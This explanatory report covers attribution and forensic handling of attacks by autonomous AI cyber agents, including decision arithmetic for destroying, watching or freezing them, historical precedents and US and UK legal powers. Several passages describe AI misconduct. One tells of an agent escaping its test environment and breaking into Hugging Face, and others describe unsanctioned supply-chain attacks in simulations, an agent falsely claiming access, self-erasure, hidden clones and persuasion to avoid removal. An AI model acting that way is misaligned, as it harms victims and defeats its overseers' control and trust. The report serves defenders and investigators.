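# Attributing attacks by autonomous cyber systems, and what captured systems reveal

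## What has to be attributed, and what can be captured

In computer security, attribution means inferring who or what is behind an attack, to a stated degree of confidence. Victims want it so they can stop harm still in progress, and governments want it so they can punish the attacker and deter others. Until recently, the attacker was nearly always a person at a keyboard using software as a tool. That has begun to change with AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps. In December 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using agents to automate attacks on government, law enforcement and critical infrastructure worldwide, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026).

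A defender who finds an agent active inside a network can shut it down at once, or keep some of it intact to try to learn who built it, who runs it and what it is for. Whether keeping it is worth the risk depends on what the defender needs to know and which parts of the attacker's system the defender can reach.

### The questions inside "who did it?"

Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, splits the question into three: which machine the attack came from, which human being set it going, and which party is ultimately responsible. With an AI model on the attacking side, three answers are too few. A fuller set forms a ladder:

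- Machines: from which computers did the attack come?
- Software: which model, and which program around it, chose and carried out the actions?
- Operator: who ran that software against this target?
- Builder: who made it?
- Sponsor: on whose behalf did the operator run it?
- Purpose: what was the attack meant to achieve?

Attribution at one level does not settle the next, as Lin shows with an invented intrusion. Someone takes control of a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a hijacked computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84. Investigators can easily find her computer, but it tells them almost nothing about the culprit. Malware on it contacts an address in Greece, where George sits at the keyboard. The logs cannot prove that it was George, because somebody else may have stolen his password. Investigators need other evidence, such as a question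 about security at the San Francisco site that George posted on a private forum eight days before the attack.

George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's head, Sergey, recently had dinner with a friend in Russia's security service, who mentioned having trouble with some activity at that site. Neither of them talked about hacking. The responsible party could be George, the gang, Russia, China or even Greece, and in Lin's view, choosing between them takes legal and political judgment as well as forensics.

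If George hands the job to an agent, the commands that reach San Francisco come from a model that a company on another continent trained, running inside a program that a stranger published for security testing. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls this pairing of model and program the adversary configuration, and separates the question of what is attacking from the older question of who is attacking. Investigators could identify the configuration exactly and be no closer to finding George, since thousands of people may use the same one. If they traced the program's author, they would find someone who had never heard of the target.

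This gap between builder and operator already exists in real cases. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) reports that Microsoft linked a tool named CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet service provider. Two months earlier, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) covered an analysis by the security firm TrendAI of the same tool's use against targets in Japan. The shared tool is weak evidence that one group did both. Builders can also lose control of their tools. The developer of ARTEX, another AI hacking tool, withdrew it on 8 October 2026, but the FBI found that altered copies and a paid edition stayed in use, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026). One copy contained a backdoor, so a third party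 may also have had access.

Investigators can sometimes identify the organization behind an attack without identifying the individuals who carried it out. In 2013 the security company Mandiant attributed years of espionage to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army with high confidence, although it could not establish the real names of the individuals it had tracked. Lin recounts the evidence: network addresses in Shanghai, keyboards set to simplified Chinese, and victims in industries that China had declared strategic. Much of this evidence came from the habits and circumstances of the human operators.

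### Where the parts of an agent sit

Conventional malware is a file, and anyone who has the file has all of the malware. An agent is made up of parts, which are often on different computers with different owners.

The model chooses the actions, and its weights are the file of numbers that stores it. The harness is the software that sends the model a description of the situation, runs the command that the model writes in reply, returns the output, and repeats. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the model receives in every session. Memory files are notes that carry over from one session to the next. Credentials are the passwords and keys that open accounts, both the operator's own and those the agent has stolen. Hosting means the computers that all this runs on.

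Where a defender should look depends on whether the operator reaches the model through a provider's interface (an API) or runs a copy.

| Part | Model reached through a provider | Model run by the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Model and weights | In the provider's data centre; the operator never holds the file | On a computer the operator owns, rents or has broken into |
| Harness | With the operator | With the operator |
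| System prompt | With the operator, and in the provider's logs | With the operator only |
| Memory files | With the operator; passages sent to the model also reach the provider's logs | With the operator only |
| Credentials | With the operator, including a key tied to an account at the provider | With the operator; no model account need exist |
| Hosting | Divided between provider and operator | All on the operator's side |

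*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an agent uses a provider's model, the provider can log the input, output, time, session and account for each call, but cannot see what the agent then does in the world. The victim sees those actions but not the account. When an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but did not identify OpenAI from the traffic. The connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together.

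Chocron and colleagues exclude operators who run their own models because the strongest models are available only through APIs. That is still true, but the gap has narrowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. When an operator runs the model, investigators have no provider's logs to search, but the operator must store the weights somewhere, and a defender or the police may find them.

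Investigators will seldom find the attacking model's weights on the victim's network. A large model's weights fill hundreds of gigabytes, while the WannaCry worm of 2017 was a file of under four megabytes. An attacker will usually leave only a small program on the victim's machine and keep the model elsewhere. A possible exception is what Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* calls an agentic implant, a small model or piece of harness on the compromised machine that makes tactical decisions without outside guidance.

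### What a defender can get hold of

A captured system is any part of the attacker's system that a defender holds. Captures differ in how far they reach into it:

1. With telemetry only, the defender has the requests and commands that arrived at the target. These can show which machines made contact and, with some confidence, which model and harness sent them.
2. An infected host adds the malware or implant and the contents of the machine's memory, which can show what tools the attacker used and which server they reported to.
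3. A seized command server, the computer from which the attacker directs operations and collects stolen data, can reveal other victims, as well as logins and payments that lead toward the operator.
4. Recovered agent files, such as transcripts, memory notes and configuration, can show what the operator asked for and what the agent decided unprompted.
5. The weights can show which model family the attacker used, and perhaps whether someone retrained it and to what end.

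Capturing more of a system does not always make an attack easier to attribute. A single invoice on a command server might be enough to identify the person who ran the system, while model weights copied from a public download may reveal nothing about that person.

Most defenders have only telemetry. Pasquini and colleagues call such a defender blind and passive. The defender can see the effects of the agent's actions on the target but cannot question the model or read its conversation. They contrast this with a campaign in which Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of Palo Alto Networks, could identify the model and harness from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally exposed. The attacker also writes part of the telemetry. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) lists request parameters and the strings that client programs use to identify themselves among the fields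 whose contents an intruder can choose. An intruder who expects an AI system to read the logs can plant instructions to it in these fields. The paper therefore keeps them separate from the fields that the cloud provider generates.

Agent files contain a written record of reasons, which older malware rarely left. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the open-source agent OpenClaw, describes how an investigator can trace an action back through the session transcript to a user's message, a memory entry, a scheduled job or the model's own earlier reasoning. Scheduled runs with no preceding message, and tasks passed to sub-agents, help show how far the agent acted alone. The study treats this step as interpretation and warns that any reconstruction will have gaps.

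### Why autonomy changes the problem

The term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent", or HACCA, comes from a March 2026 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It means a fully autonomous system that can plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. To qualify, a system must be capable of an operation that would now take about ten experienced hackers ("roughly tens" in Just Security's summary) several months and a budget of around a million dollars. It must also be able to sustain itself by setting up its infrastructure, obtaining computing power and money, coordinating its copies and avoiding shutdown.

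Such a system removes much of the evidence that a person at a keyboard would leave. Lin notes that typing rhythm can identify an individual and that a keyboard's language setting hints at nationality. When a model composes the commands, the target's records contain neither. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes the 2025 espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic assessed as Chinese state-sponsored. People set the objectives and rough limits, while Anthropic's own Claude Code did most of the intrusion. People still had to step in because the agent claimed access it did not have. Every such intervention can leave a trace, and the institute's report argues that operators who fear attribution may therefore prefer more autonomy. With more autonomy, the human evidence lies mostly in instructions, accounts and payments, and Irregular points out that an operator can spread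 the work over several model providers so that each sees only a fragment.

Agents built on the same model also act alike. Investigators have long grouped intrusions by shared habits, assuming that the habits belong to a team. If the habits come from a model instead, investigators can mistake two unrelated criminals who use it for one group, or one criminal who switches models for two. Traces of different models can also mix on a single machine. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports tests in which one model built on a break-in that a different model had made earlier.

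Just Security expects HACCAs to make attribution even harder by continually changing their behaviour. Pasquini and colleagues found, however, that agents told to conceal their identity still left useful behavioural evidence. Those agents were told to give a false model name, which is a mild disguise, so the result may not apply to a system designed from the start to vary its behaviour.

An agent may also depart from its orders, which complicates the question of purpose. Lin described a similar problem in loosely run organisations, where a subordinate does what seems to fit the leader's intent and goes too far. With agents, there may be no hostile intent. Chocron and colleagues list faulty instructions, goals the agent derived for itself, and text on a web page that redirected it as possible causes. AISI reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned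 supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. Working out what an agent was trying to do therefore does not establish what its operator wanted, and who is responsible for the difference is partly a legal question.

The institute's report guessed that HACCAs would become feasible between 2028 and 2030. The estimate is based on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that it completes half the time. The report set the threshold at one working month, about 192 hours. In software engineering, the best model's time horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025, which leaves log₂(192 ÷ 6.57) ≈ 4.9 doublings. At seven months per doubling, models would reach the threshold in late 2028. In cyber tasks, the starting point was 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, which leaves 7.2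 doublings. At eight months per doubling, they would reach it in spring 2030. The report calls this a naive extrapolation.

The eight-month figure was already out of date. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months, and two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded even that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The same calculation with 4.7 months instead of eight gives spring 2028. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the newer rate at 80% reliability, while the starting point is for 50%.

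A version of Claude Mythos completed every attack simulation AISI then had, though AISI notes that its simulated networks lacked active defenders (The Decoder, *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*). In November 2026, Google described what it called the first fully automated cyberattack and attributed it to Russian-speaking hackers, according to Otto (2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Switzerland has confirmed five attacks with AI agents, four of them successful (The Hacker News, 2026, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*).

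So autonomous systems already meet the break-in half of the definition at least in part, well before 2028. The self-sustaining half is harder to judge from these cases, because the attacks were too short to test whether an agent could keep its own servers, money and copies going for months. The intruder at the internet provider took three servers in 13 minutes, and The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes an attack that was also over within a day.

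## Destroying, watching or seizing an attacking system

A defender has three broad options for dealing with an attacking agent: destroy it at once, leave it running and record what it does, or freeze it and save a copy to study. Destroying it at once rules out studying it afterwards, while a defender who is watching it can still destroy it later.

### What each option gains and loses

Destroying an agent means ending its processes, cancelling the credentials it stole and rebuilding the machines it touched. This stops the harm on those machines within minutes. Logs stored elsewhere survive, but the contents of memory are lost, and they may have included the only copy of an encryption key, the agent's current instructions or the address of a command server. Defenders can also destroy only the parts of the system they can access. If the model runs on a provider's systems and the harness on a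 rented server, wiping the victim's machine removes only an implant, and the operator can try again the next day.

Watching an attacking agent lets investigators keep collecting evidence. They can see which files it looks for, where it sends them and what it does when a step fails, and each new connection gives them another chance to trace it. Meanwhile, the agent keeps stealing or damaging data, perhaps on machines whose owners never agreed to let it keep running. It may also detect the surveillance and change its behaviour, hide or leave.

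Freezing stops the agent while preserving its state. In the simplest case, investigators pause a virtual machine, copy its memory and disk, and cut it off from the network. They can then take weeks to analyze it. But a frozen agent makes no new connections that they could trace to its operator, and the operator will probably notice that it has stopped communicating. If the evidence is on a command server in another country, the victim will usually need the police or a court to get access.

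*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats something like freezing as the middle stage of a response to an AI that has escaped human control. Responders first contain the system by cutting off the computers, networks and power it depends on. The system may survive containment, as long as it cannot operate freely. Responders must then neutralise it before they lift the restrictions, or it could operate freely again. Investigators could study the system between these two steps.

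### When waiting is worth its cost

Waiting makes sense only if the defender expects to learn something that will change a later decision. The defender should delay destruction only if the value of what the extra time will reveal, beyond what the logs already show, exceeds the added harm plus the risk of losing the system. In symbols, delay if

V > h × t + q × L

where V is the value of the extra knowledge, h the harm the system does per hour, t the number of hours, q the chance of losing the system in that time, and L the cost of losing it.

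Suppose the logs narrow the suspects to two, with a 60% chance that A is responsible and a 40% chance that B is. Responding against the wrong one causes a loss of 100 units, and responding against the right one causes none. A government that acts now will respond against A and be wrong 40% of the time, for an average loss of 40. Suppose further analysis would identify the culprit 90% of the time, whether it is A or B. A government that follows the analysis will be wrong 10% of the time, for an average loss of 10, so the analysis is worth 40 − 10 = 30 units.

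If the analysis takes ten hours of watching and the agent does 2 units of harm an hour, the delay allows 20 units of harm, and the government is still 10 units better off than if it had destroyed the agent at once. At 5 units an hour, the delay allows 50 units of harm, and the government would have done better to destroy the agent at once. The break-even rate is 3 units an hour.

The analysis is valuable only because it can change the response. A finding against B raises the probability that B is responsible from 40% to 0.36 ÷ 0.42, or about 86%, and the government switches targets. An analysis that was only 60% accurate would be worthless here, because a finding against B would only make the two suspects equally likely. Good logs reduce the value of waiting. If they had already put the probability that A was responsible at 85%, acting now would carry an expected loss of 15. The 90% accurate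 analysis would reduce that loss by only 5, less than the 10 units lost by watching for ten hours, even at 1 unit an hour.

If investigators freeze a copy of the agent, the harm stops as soon as they finish copying. Suppose copying takes one hour and the analysis is 80% accurate, because investigators cannot watch a frozen agent make new connections. Wrong responses then add an average of 20 units of harm, and the hour's delay adds 2 or 5 units, depending on the rate of harm. At either rate, the total is lower than for both alternatives.

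Some systems may erase themselves when they detect interference. If a system does this before the analysis produces anything, the government is left with its original guess and an average cost of 40. The table gives the average total cost of each option, including wrong responses and harm during the delay. These totals are based on the assumption that the harm continues for the whole period even if the system erases itself.

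| Option | Harm of 2 an hour | Harm of 5 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy at once | 40 | 40 |
| Watch for ten hours | 30 | 60 |
| Watch for ten hours, one-in-three chance of self-erasure | 40 | 70 |
| Freeze within one hour | 22 | 25 |
| Freeze within one hour, one-in-two chance of self-erasure | 32 | 35 |

Trying to freeze the agent can be worthwhile even when the attempt will probably fail. If the agent erases itself, the defender has lost an hour but is otherwise in roughly the same position as after destroying it immediately. At 5 units of harm an hour, the attempt is worthwhile unless the chance of self-erasure is above 75%.

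That reasoning fails if the agent escapes instead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it reaches other machines and does another 100 units of damage there. The watcher would also lose the 30 units of knowledge, so L is 130 and q × L is 13. Even at 2 units of harm an hour, watching now has an expected loss of 33 units and a benefit of 30. Freezing stays slightly ahead, by 6 units at the lower rate of harm and 3 at the higher.

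The example shows which facts the decision depends on, but nobody in the middle of an attack will have figures this precise. The accuracy of the analysis is especially hard to guess, because an attacker who plants a false flag can make careful investigators confident in the wrong answer. A defender has no reason to wait unless they can name a decision that the extra knowledge might change.

### What a wrong response could cost

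A wrong response could be very harmful when the victim is a country. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of a RAND crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted about two hours, and participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security. At the start they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water systems and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. After they debated a response, the game moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

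Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, players regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, players wanted a broad international coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, players needed China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread further. A government would find it very hard to mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time.

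Some measures made sense whoever was responsible. Players wanted to harden critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attackers might have compromised, and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these no-regret responses. Under the decision rule, these responses should never wait for attribution, because no finding about the culprit would change them. Further analysis helps only with responses that depend on the culprit, such as retaliation or an appeal for help.

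Players also said it would be valuable to capture versions of the attacking model and analyse them quickly. They wanted to know who had made or owned the agents and whether the attack was deliberate or accidental. Many doubted that the government could do this alone, because most people with the necessary skills work for private companies.

The exercises are better evidence that officials would want attribution than that attribution would help them. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other research organizations and seven were current or former senior principals. No run gave some players a fast attribution and withheld it from others, so nobody could compare decisions made with and without it. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs let players attribute attacks quickly.

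Uncertainty can also make governments either more cautious or more aggressive. In another set of crisis games, described in a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025), greater doubt about whether a government was behind a cyberattack led to slower and more tentative responses. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". In the RAND exercises, by contrast, players said that uncertainty about further attacks would make them more aggressive. An undecided government might therefore hold back while the damage grows, or strike the wrong party early.

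RAND has used the same format for the opposite problem, in which the United States decides what to do about another country's AI. Girven lists one such exercise, Cyber Surprise, among the project's scenarios in its newsletter. RAND reported on the exercise in March 2026, and it concerns whether to acquire a rival's model or disrupt it. Acquiring a copy may show what the model can do, but the rival can keep using the original. Disruption hinders that use but may also alert the rival to the intrusion.

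### Four precedents

Investigators have faced this choice for decades, and in one case they chose to watch. In August 1986, Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, traced an accounting error to an intruder who had full control of one of them. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory left the intruder's access open and recorded every keystroke for most of a year. The intruder tried to enter about 450 computers, many at military sites, and succeeded with more than 30.

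Stoll's team took precautions to limit the harm. They put printers and separate recording computers on the incoming lines, where even an intruder with full control of the system could not see them. An alarm called the operator's pager whenever someone used a stolen account. The operator could break the connection if the intruder began to delete files, or add electrical noise that looked like a bad connection if the intruder began downloading sensitive material. The intruder read the team's email, so they discussed the case by telephone and planted a few false emails to make the intruder feel secure.

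Early evidence led Stoll to suspect, wrongly, a student at the nearby University of California, and for a while the team misread clues such as German passwords and long network delays. Tracing the connections led to a defence contractor in Virginia, then to universities in Germany and finally to a particular German city, but the calls were too short for technicians to find the individual telephone. So the team wrote bogus files about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the US missile defence programme. The intruder spent more than an hour reading them, long enough to complete the trace. A few months later, someone in the United States wrote to a fictitious secretary named in the files and asked for documents, which suggested espionage.

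Investigators traced the intruder to Hannover, as Time's *A Bold Raid on Computer Security* recounts. In 1990 a German court convicted Markus Hess and two associates of selling material to the KGB. If the laboratory had shut the intruder out in August 1986, it would have had only a theory that he was a student prankster.

Watching let the intruder destroy several running tasks and unknowingly cause a physics experiment to lose data. But the laboratory did no classified research, and Stoll's team or the authorities generally warned the other sites under attack. Most of those sites shut the intruder out immediately. They lost little by doing so, because Berkeley was still collecting evidence. When many organizations face the same attacker, one can watch on behalf of all while the rest protect themselves.

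The Akutan Zero is an example of seizing an attacking system that could do no further harm. On 4 June 1942, ground fire hit a Japanese Zero fighter over Dutch Harbor, Alaska. Its pilot, Tadayoshi Koga, tried to land on nearby Akutan Island in what looked like a field but was a bog, and the aircraft flipped over and killed him. His wingmen had orders to destroy any Zero that came down intact in enemy territory, but they thought he might still be alive and could not bring themselves to shoot, according to Invention & Technology's *Koga's Zero*. An American patrol spotted the wreck on 10 July. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Captured Zero Fighters Yielded Intelligence for Allies* describes how the US Navy salvaged it, repaired it in San Diego and flew it.

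Newser's *How Koga's Zero Helped America Win WW2* reports that the test pilot, Eddie Sanders, soon found that the Zero was less manoeuvrable at high speed, stalled in steep dives and rolled more easily to the left than to the right. The capture revealed weaknesses that American pilots could exploit, but it contributed nothing to attribution, because the US Navy already knew who had built the aircraft and who flew it. The prototype of the Hellcat, the fighter that later outmatched the Zero, first flew in June 1942, before the Americans had found the wreck, so the capture did not inspire its design, though popular accounts sometimes say it did.

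A captured agent could be useful in the same way, because investigators could run a copy repeatedly in a closed test network to see which defences stop it. That knowledge belongs in V even if the analysis never identifies the operator. As with the wingmen's orders, a builder who fears capture can prepare for it, in this case by programming the system to erase itself. Unlike those orders, self-erasure does not depend on anyone's willingness to risk killing a friend who might still be alive in the cockpit.

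Police combined all three options against Emotet, a network of infected computers whose operators sold access to other criminals. German federal police began investigating it in August 2018 and traced its servers from one country to the next. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took over several hundred servers and redirected the infected machines to computers under police control. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected machines over about the preceding nine months. Dutch police recovered a database of stolen email addresses and passwords, which let them warn the victims. Ukrainian police identified two people they accused of keeping the network running.

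The police used the servers they had taken over to send the infected computers a modified version of Emotet that could no longer reach the criminals and would uninstall itself three months later, on 25 April. The German police said they needed to identify the affected systems before the malware was removed, to secure evidence and let the owners clean up properly. The delay carried little risk because Emotet itself could do little further harm once the machines had lost contact with the criminals.

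Emotet did far more harm during the investigation before the takeover, because it kept infecting computers for more than two years while the police mapped it. Seizing the few servers they knew about in 2018 would probably have achieved little, because the operators could have moved to others. Even the complete takeover did not last, and by November 2021 researchers were seeing new versions of Emotet, which another criminal network was helping to spread.

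LockBit was a ransomware business in which a core group wrote the software and affiliates used it to encrypt victims' files and demand payment. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners announced that they had infiltrated the group's systems, taken over the website where it published stolen data, and shut down 34 servers in eight countries. The seized systems contained source code, messages, details of 194 affiliates, and more than a thousand keys that victims could use to recover their files. Investigators also found data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it.

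The seizure supported attributions that would have been hard to make from the telemetry of individual attacks. In May 2024 Britain, the United States and Australia named Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, as LockBit's administrator. That October the British agency used LockBit's own records to link one affiliate to Evil Corp, an older Russian crime group. Identifying Khoroshev allowed governments to impose sanctions on him, but it did not lead to his arrest.

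The agency also reported that affiliates built more than 7,000 attacks with LockBit's tools between June 2022 and February 2024, an average of about 350 a month. Not all of them succeeded, but the figure gives some idea of the harm that could occur during each additional month of preparation. The police did not get everything. Within a week, LockBit's administrator had put up a new website and said that some backup servers had escaped because they did not run the vulnerable software that the administrator believed the police had used to get in.

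The rule fits these four cases fairly well. Stoll could keep the harm low while he watched, the Zero was already harmless, and the Emotet police cut off the criminals before taking three more months. The long investigations of Emotet and LockBit are harder to judge, because they produced a lot of evidence but nobody knows how many victims an earlier, less thorough operation would have spared. All four cases are also remembered successes, and investigations that watched an intruder for months and learned nothing are rarely written up.

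### The case for destroying at once

Stoll could keep up with a human intruder. When the alarm went off at four in the morning, he was logged in within two minutes. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's system carried out 17,600 actions in four days, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*. That is an average of about 183 an hour, or three a minute. At that speed, a human watcher who waits for a dangerous command before cutting the connection will often be too late, so anyone who wants to watch an agent safely needs automatic limits on what it can reach. Speed does not always favour the attacker, however, because the volume of activity also helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion quickly.

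The example above used a constant rate of harm, which is wrong for anything that spreads. An agent might do only a tenth of a unit of harm in its first hour but double its rate every hour. Watching it for eight hours would allow about 26 units of harm, still less than the 30 units the analysis is worth, but nine hours would allow 51 and ten would allow 102. A defender who plans to watch for a few more hours may not notice when the harm exceeds the value of the analysis.

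The WannaCry worm of 2017 reached some 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days, and the US government did not publicly blame North Korea until seven months later. Leaving infected machines running would not have helped investigators, because every machine contained the same file. When an attacker leaves many identical copies, investigators need to preserve only one or two, and everyone else can delete theirs. Unlike copies of a worm, each copy of an agent may have its own memory files and instructions, but investigators still need only one or two examples of whatever the copies share.

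An organization that watches an agent run learns about its attacker, but much of the harm falls on the agent's next victims. The value of h therefore has to include damage to everyone the agent can reach, which a defender is badly placed to estimate. Leaving the agent's access open may also let in a second attacker, since RAND warns that AI agents can easily build on an earlier break-in.

Defenders might also be unable to keep track of a capable agent. Just Security predicts that highly autonomous systems will run many copies in parallel and keep changing how they receive commands. The copy a defender is watching could then be a small and unrepresentative part of the operation. Gruetzemacher adds that a hostile system may leave dormant clones on other devices, or use deception and persuasion to avoid removal. Researchers studying a contained system would also be exposed to that persuasion.

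However, dormant clones are also a reason not to rely on destruction. If copies exist elsewhere, deleting the visible one stops little and may remove the evidence that would have led to the rest. An incomplete operation can also leave an attacker able to rebuild, as happened with LockBit's backup servers. The best response is then to cut off the visible copy immediately and examine it for signs of others, provided the defender can do that quickly enough.

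For accidents, such as automated systems whose interactions run out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that stop everything quickly and allow a quick restart. Gruetzemacher also recommends responding to an AI that is working to undermine human control with deliberate steps of increasing severity, with officials checking what is going on as they escalate. But a defender may not know at first which kind of incident it is. A circuit breaker that freezes systems and keeps their memory would stop the harm while preserving the evidence needed to find out.

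Destroying an agent immediately is clearly right when it is interfering with equipment that keeps people alive and defenders cannot freeze it just as quickly. It is also right when investigators can already identify the culprit well enough from the logs, or have a good copy of the agent from elsewhere. In many other cases the main alternative to destruction is a fast freeze, because long observation is worthwhile only where the defender can keep the harm low.

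### Legal powers to seize or delete

A victim can usually freeze or wipe its own machines without asking a court. But in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to enter someone else's computer without authorization, with no general exception for victims pursuing an attacker. The server the victim wants to enter may also belong to an innocent third party, like Karen's computer in Arkansas.

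Federal investigators can ask for a warrant under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Judges could once generally authorize searches only within their own district, which made it hard to get a warrant for a computer whose location was unknown. Since December 2016, a judge in a district where activity related to the crime may have occurred can authorize remote access to computers outside it if someone has used technology to conceal where the computer is, or if the investigation concerns computers that an attacker has damaged in five or more districts. The second condition allows a single warrant to cover victims across the country.

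The rule's text covers searching computers and seizing or copying information, but the Justice Department has also used it to delete malware. In April 2021 it announced that the FBI had copied and removed web shells, small programs that give an intruder remote control, from hundreds of American computers running Microsoft's Exchange email software. The FBI did not fix the flaw that had let the intruders in or look for other malware on the machines. It tried to notify the owners, some of whom would have learned only afterwards that the government had accessed their computers. The operation shows that investigators can keep a copy of malware while deleting the original.

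Such a warrant gives the FBI no authority over computers in another country. In the Emotet case, the bureau relied on foreign police to take over servers abroad, and the LockBit operation needed cooperation in all eight countries where the servers were located. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows senior law enforcement officers to authorize interference with computer equipment, usually with a judicial commissioner's approval.

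Companies can sometimes seize servers through the civil courts instead. In 2011 Microsoft obtained a court order that let it and US marshals remove the Rustock spam network's command servers from hosting centres in several American cities. This works when the servers are in the court's territory and stay there long enough for someone to seize them.

Even an urgent warrant takes time to write and approve, and the intruder at the internet provider took over three servers in 13 minutes. In an attack that fast, the victim and the hosting companies will decide whether anything is left to seize.

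## Preserving a running agent as evidence

A defender who decides to keep an attacking agent has to copy it while it is still running. Its most useful parts disappear when it stops, including much of the evidence about what it was doing and why. Most of the settled procedure that investigators use for ordinary computers also applies to agents.

### The established order

Some evidence on a computer lasts for years and some for less than a second, so investigators collect the most short-lived evidence first. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, set out the usual order in a best-practice document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet:

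1. The processor's registers and cache
2. Memory, with the tables of running programs and network routes
3. Temporary files
4. Disks
5. Logs on other machines
6. The physical set-up and network layout
7. Archived media

NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, official US guidance from 2006, recommends recording network connections and login sessions before copying memory, because a connection may time out while investigators are collecting other data.

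Copying memory changes it, because the copying program needs some memory to run. Investigators therefore use small tools, which they bring on read-only media in case the intruder has replaced the machine's own. Even these tools can return false data if malware controls the operating system.

After making a copy, investigators compute its hash, a short string derived from the whole file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different string. Anyone can later recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the copy. But the hash cannot show that the data was genuine when investigators copied it.

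The chain of custody is the written record that accompanies the copy. Brezinski and Killalea want it to show who found the evidence, where and when, who has handled or examined it, who held it during each period, how it was stored, and how each transfer took place. An entry might read: "02:31 UTC. Memory image, 64 GB, SHA-256 beginning 9f3a. Taken by A. Silva, hash checked by J. Okoro. Encrypted drive 7, evidence safe." Investigators also record how far off the machine's clock is, since an error of a few minutes can make an effect seem to come before its cause.

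The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012), requires that the handling of evidence be repeatable, so that someone who follows the same procedure gets the same result. This is difficult with a running computer's memory because its contents change between copies, so the copies won't have matching hashes as two copies of an idle disk would. If investigators can pause the machine first, the memory stops changing and the copies match.

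### What is short-lived in an agent

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt this order to AI systems. Their list begins with the memory of the chips that run the model, then the context, then network traffic and tool calls in progress, then the host computer's memory. Logs, stored notes, weights and training data follow. The proposal is academic, and nobody has tested it on a body of real investigations. They consider the chips' memory largely out of reach with current tools. If the attacker uses a provider's model, the chips are also in the provider's data centre.

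For each call to the model, the harness assembles a new context, which is all the text the model works from. It includes standing instructions, the conversation so far, notes from memory files and the output of earlier commands. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* found that OpenClaw never stores the assembled context on disk. OpenClaw's transcripts contain much of the text that went into it, but the agent may have rewritten its memory files since, and in long sessions it replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary. Many providers also return only a summary of the model's reasoning, so even a perfect copy of the harness may lack the full reasoning.

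If the agent's context is lost, investigators may miss a third party who redirected the agent by planting text on a page it read, because that text might be the only sign of their involvement. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting agent incidents, warns that manipulated context may exist only briefly and recommends storing the full context in a tamper-proof form. A defender cannot expect an attacker to keep such a record, so the best remaining source is often the memory of the computer running the agent.

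This text can remain in memory after the agent has finished using it. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested software that runs models on personal computers. They put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched the program's memory for it after the model had answered. They recovered prompts as plain text because the software had made several copies while processing the request and had not erased them. Deliberate clean-up reduced the number of leftover copies but did not remove them all. The experiment covered only models running locally. A harness that calls a provider must also assemble the text in memory before sending it, but may overwrite that text sooner.

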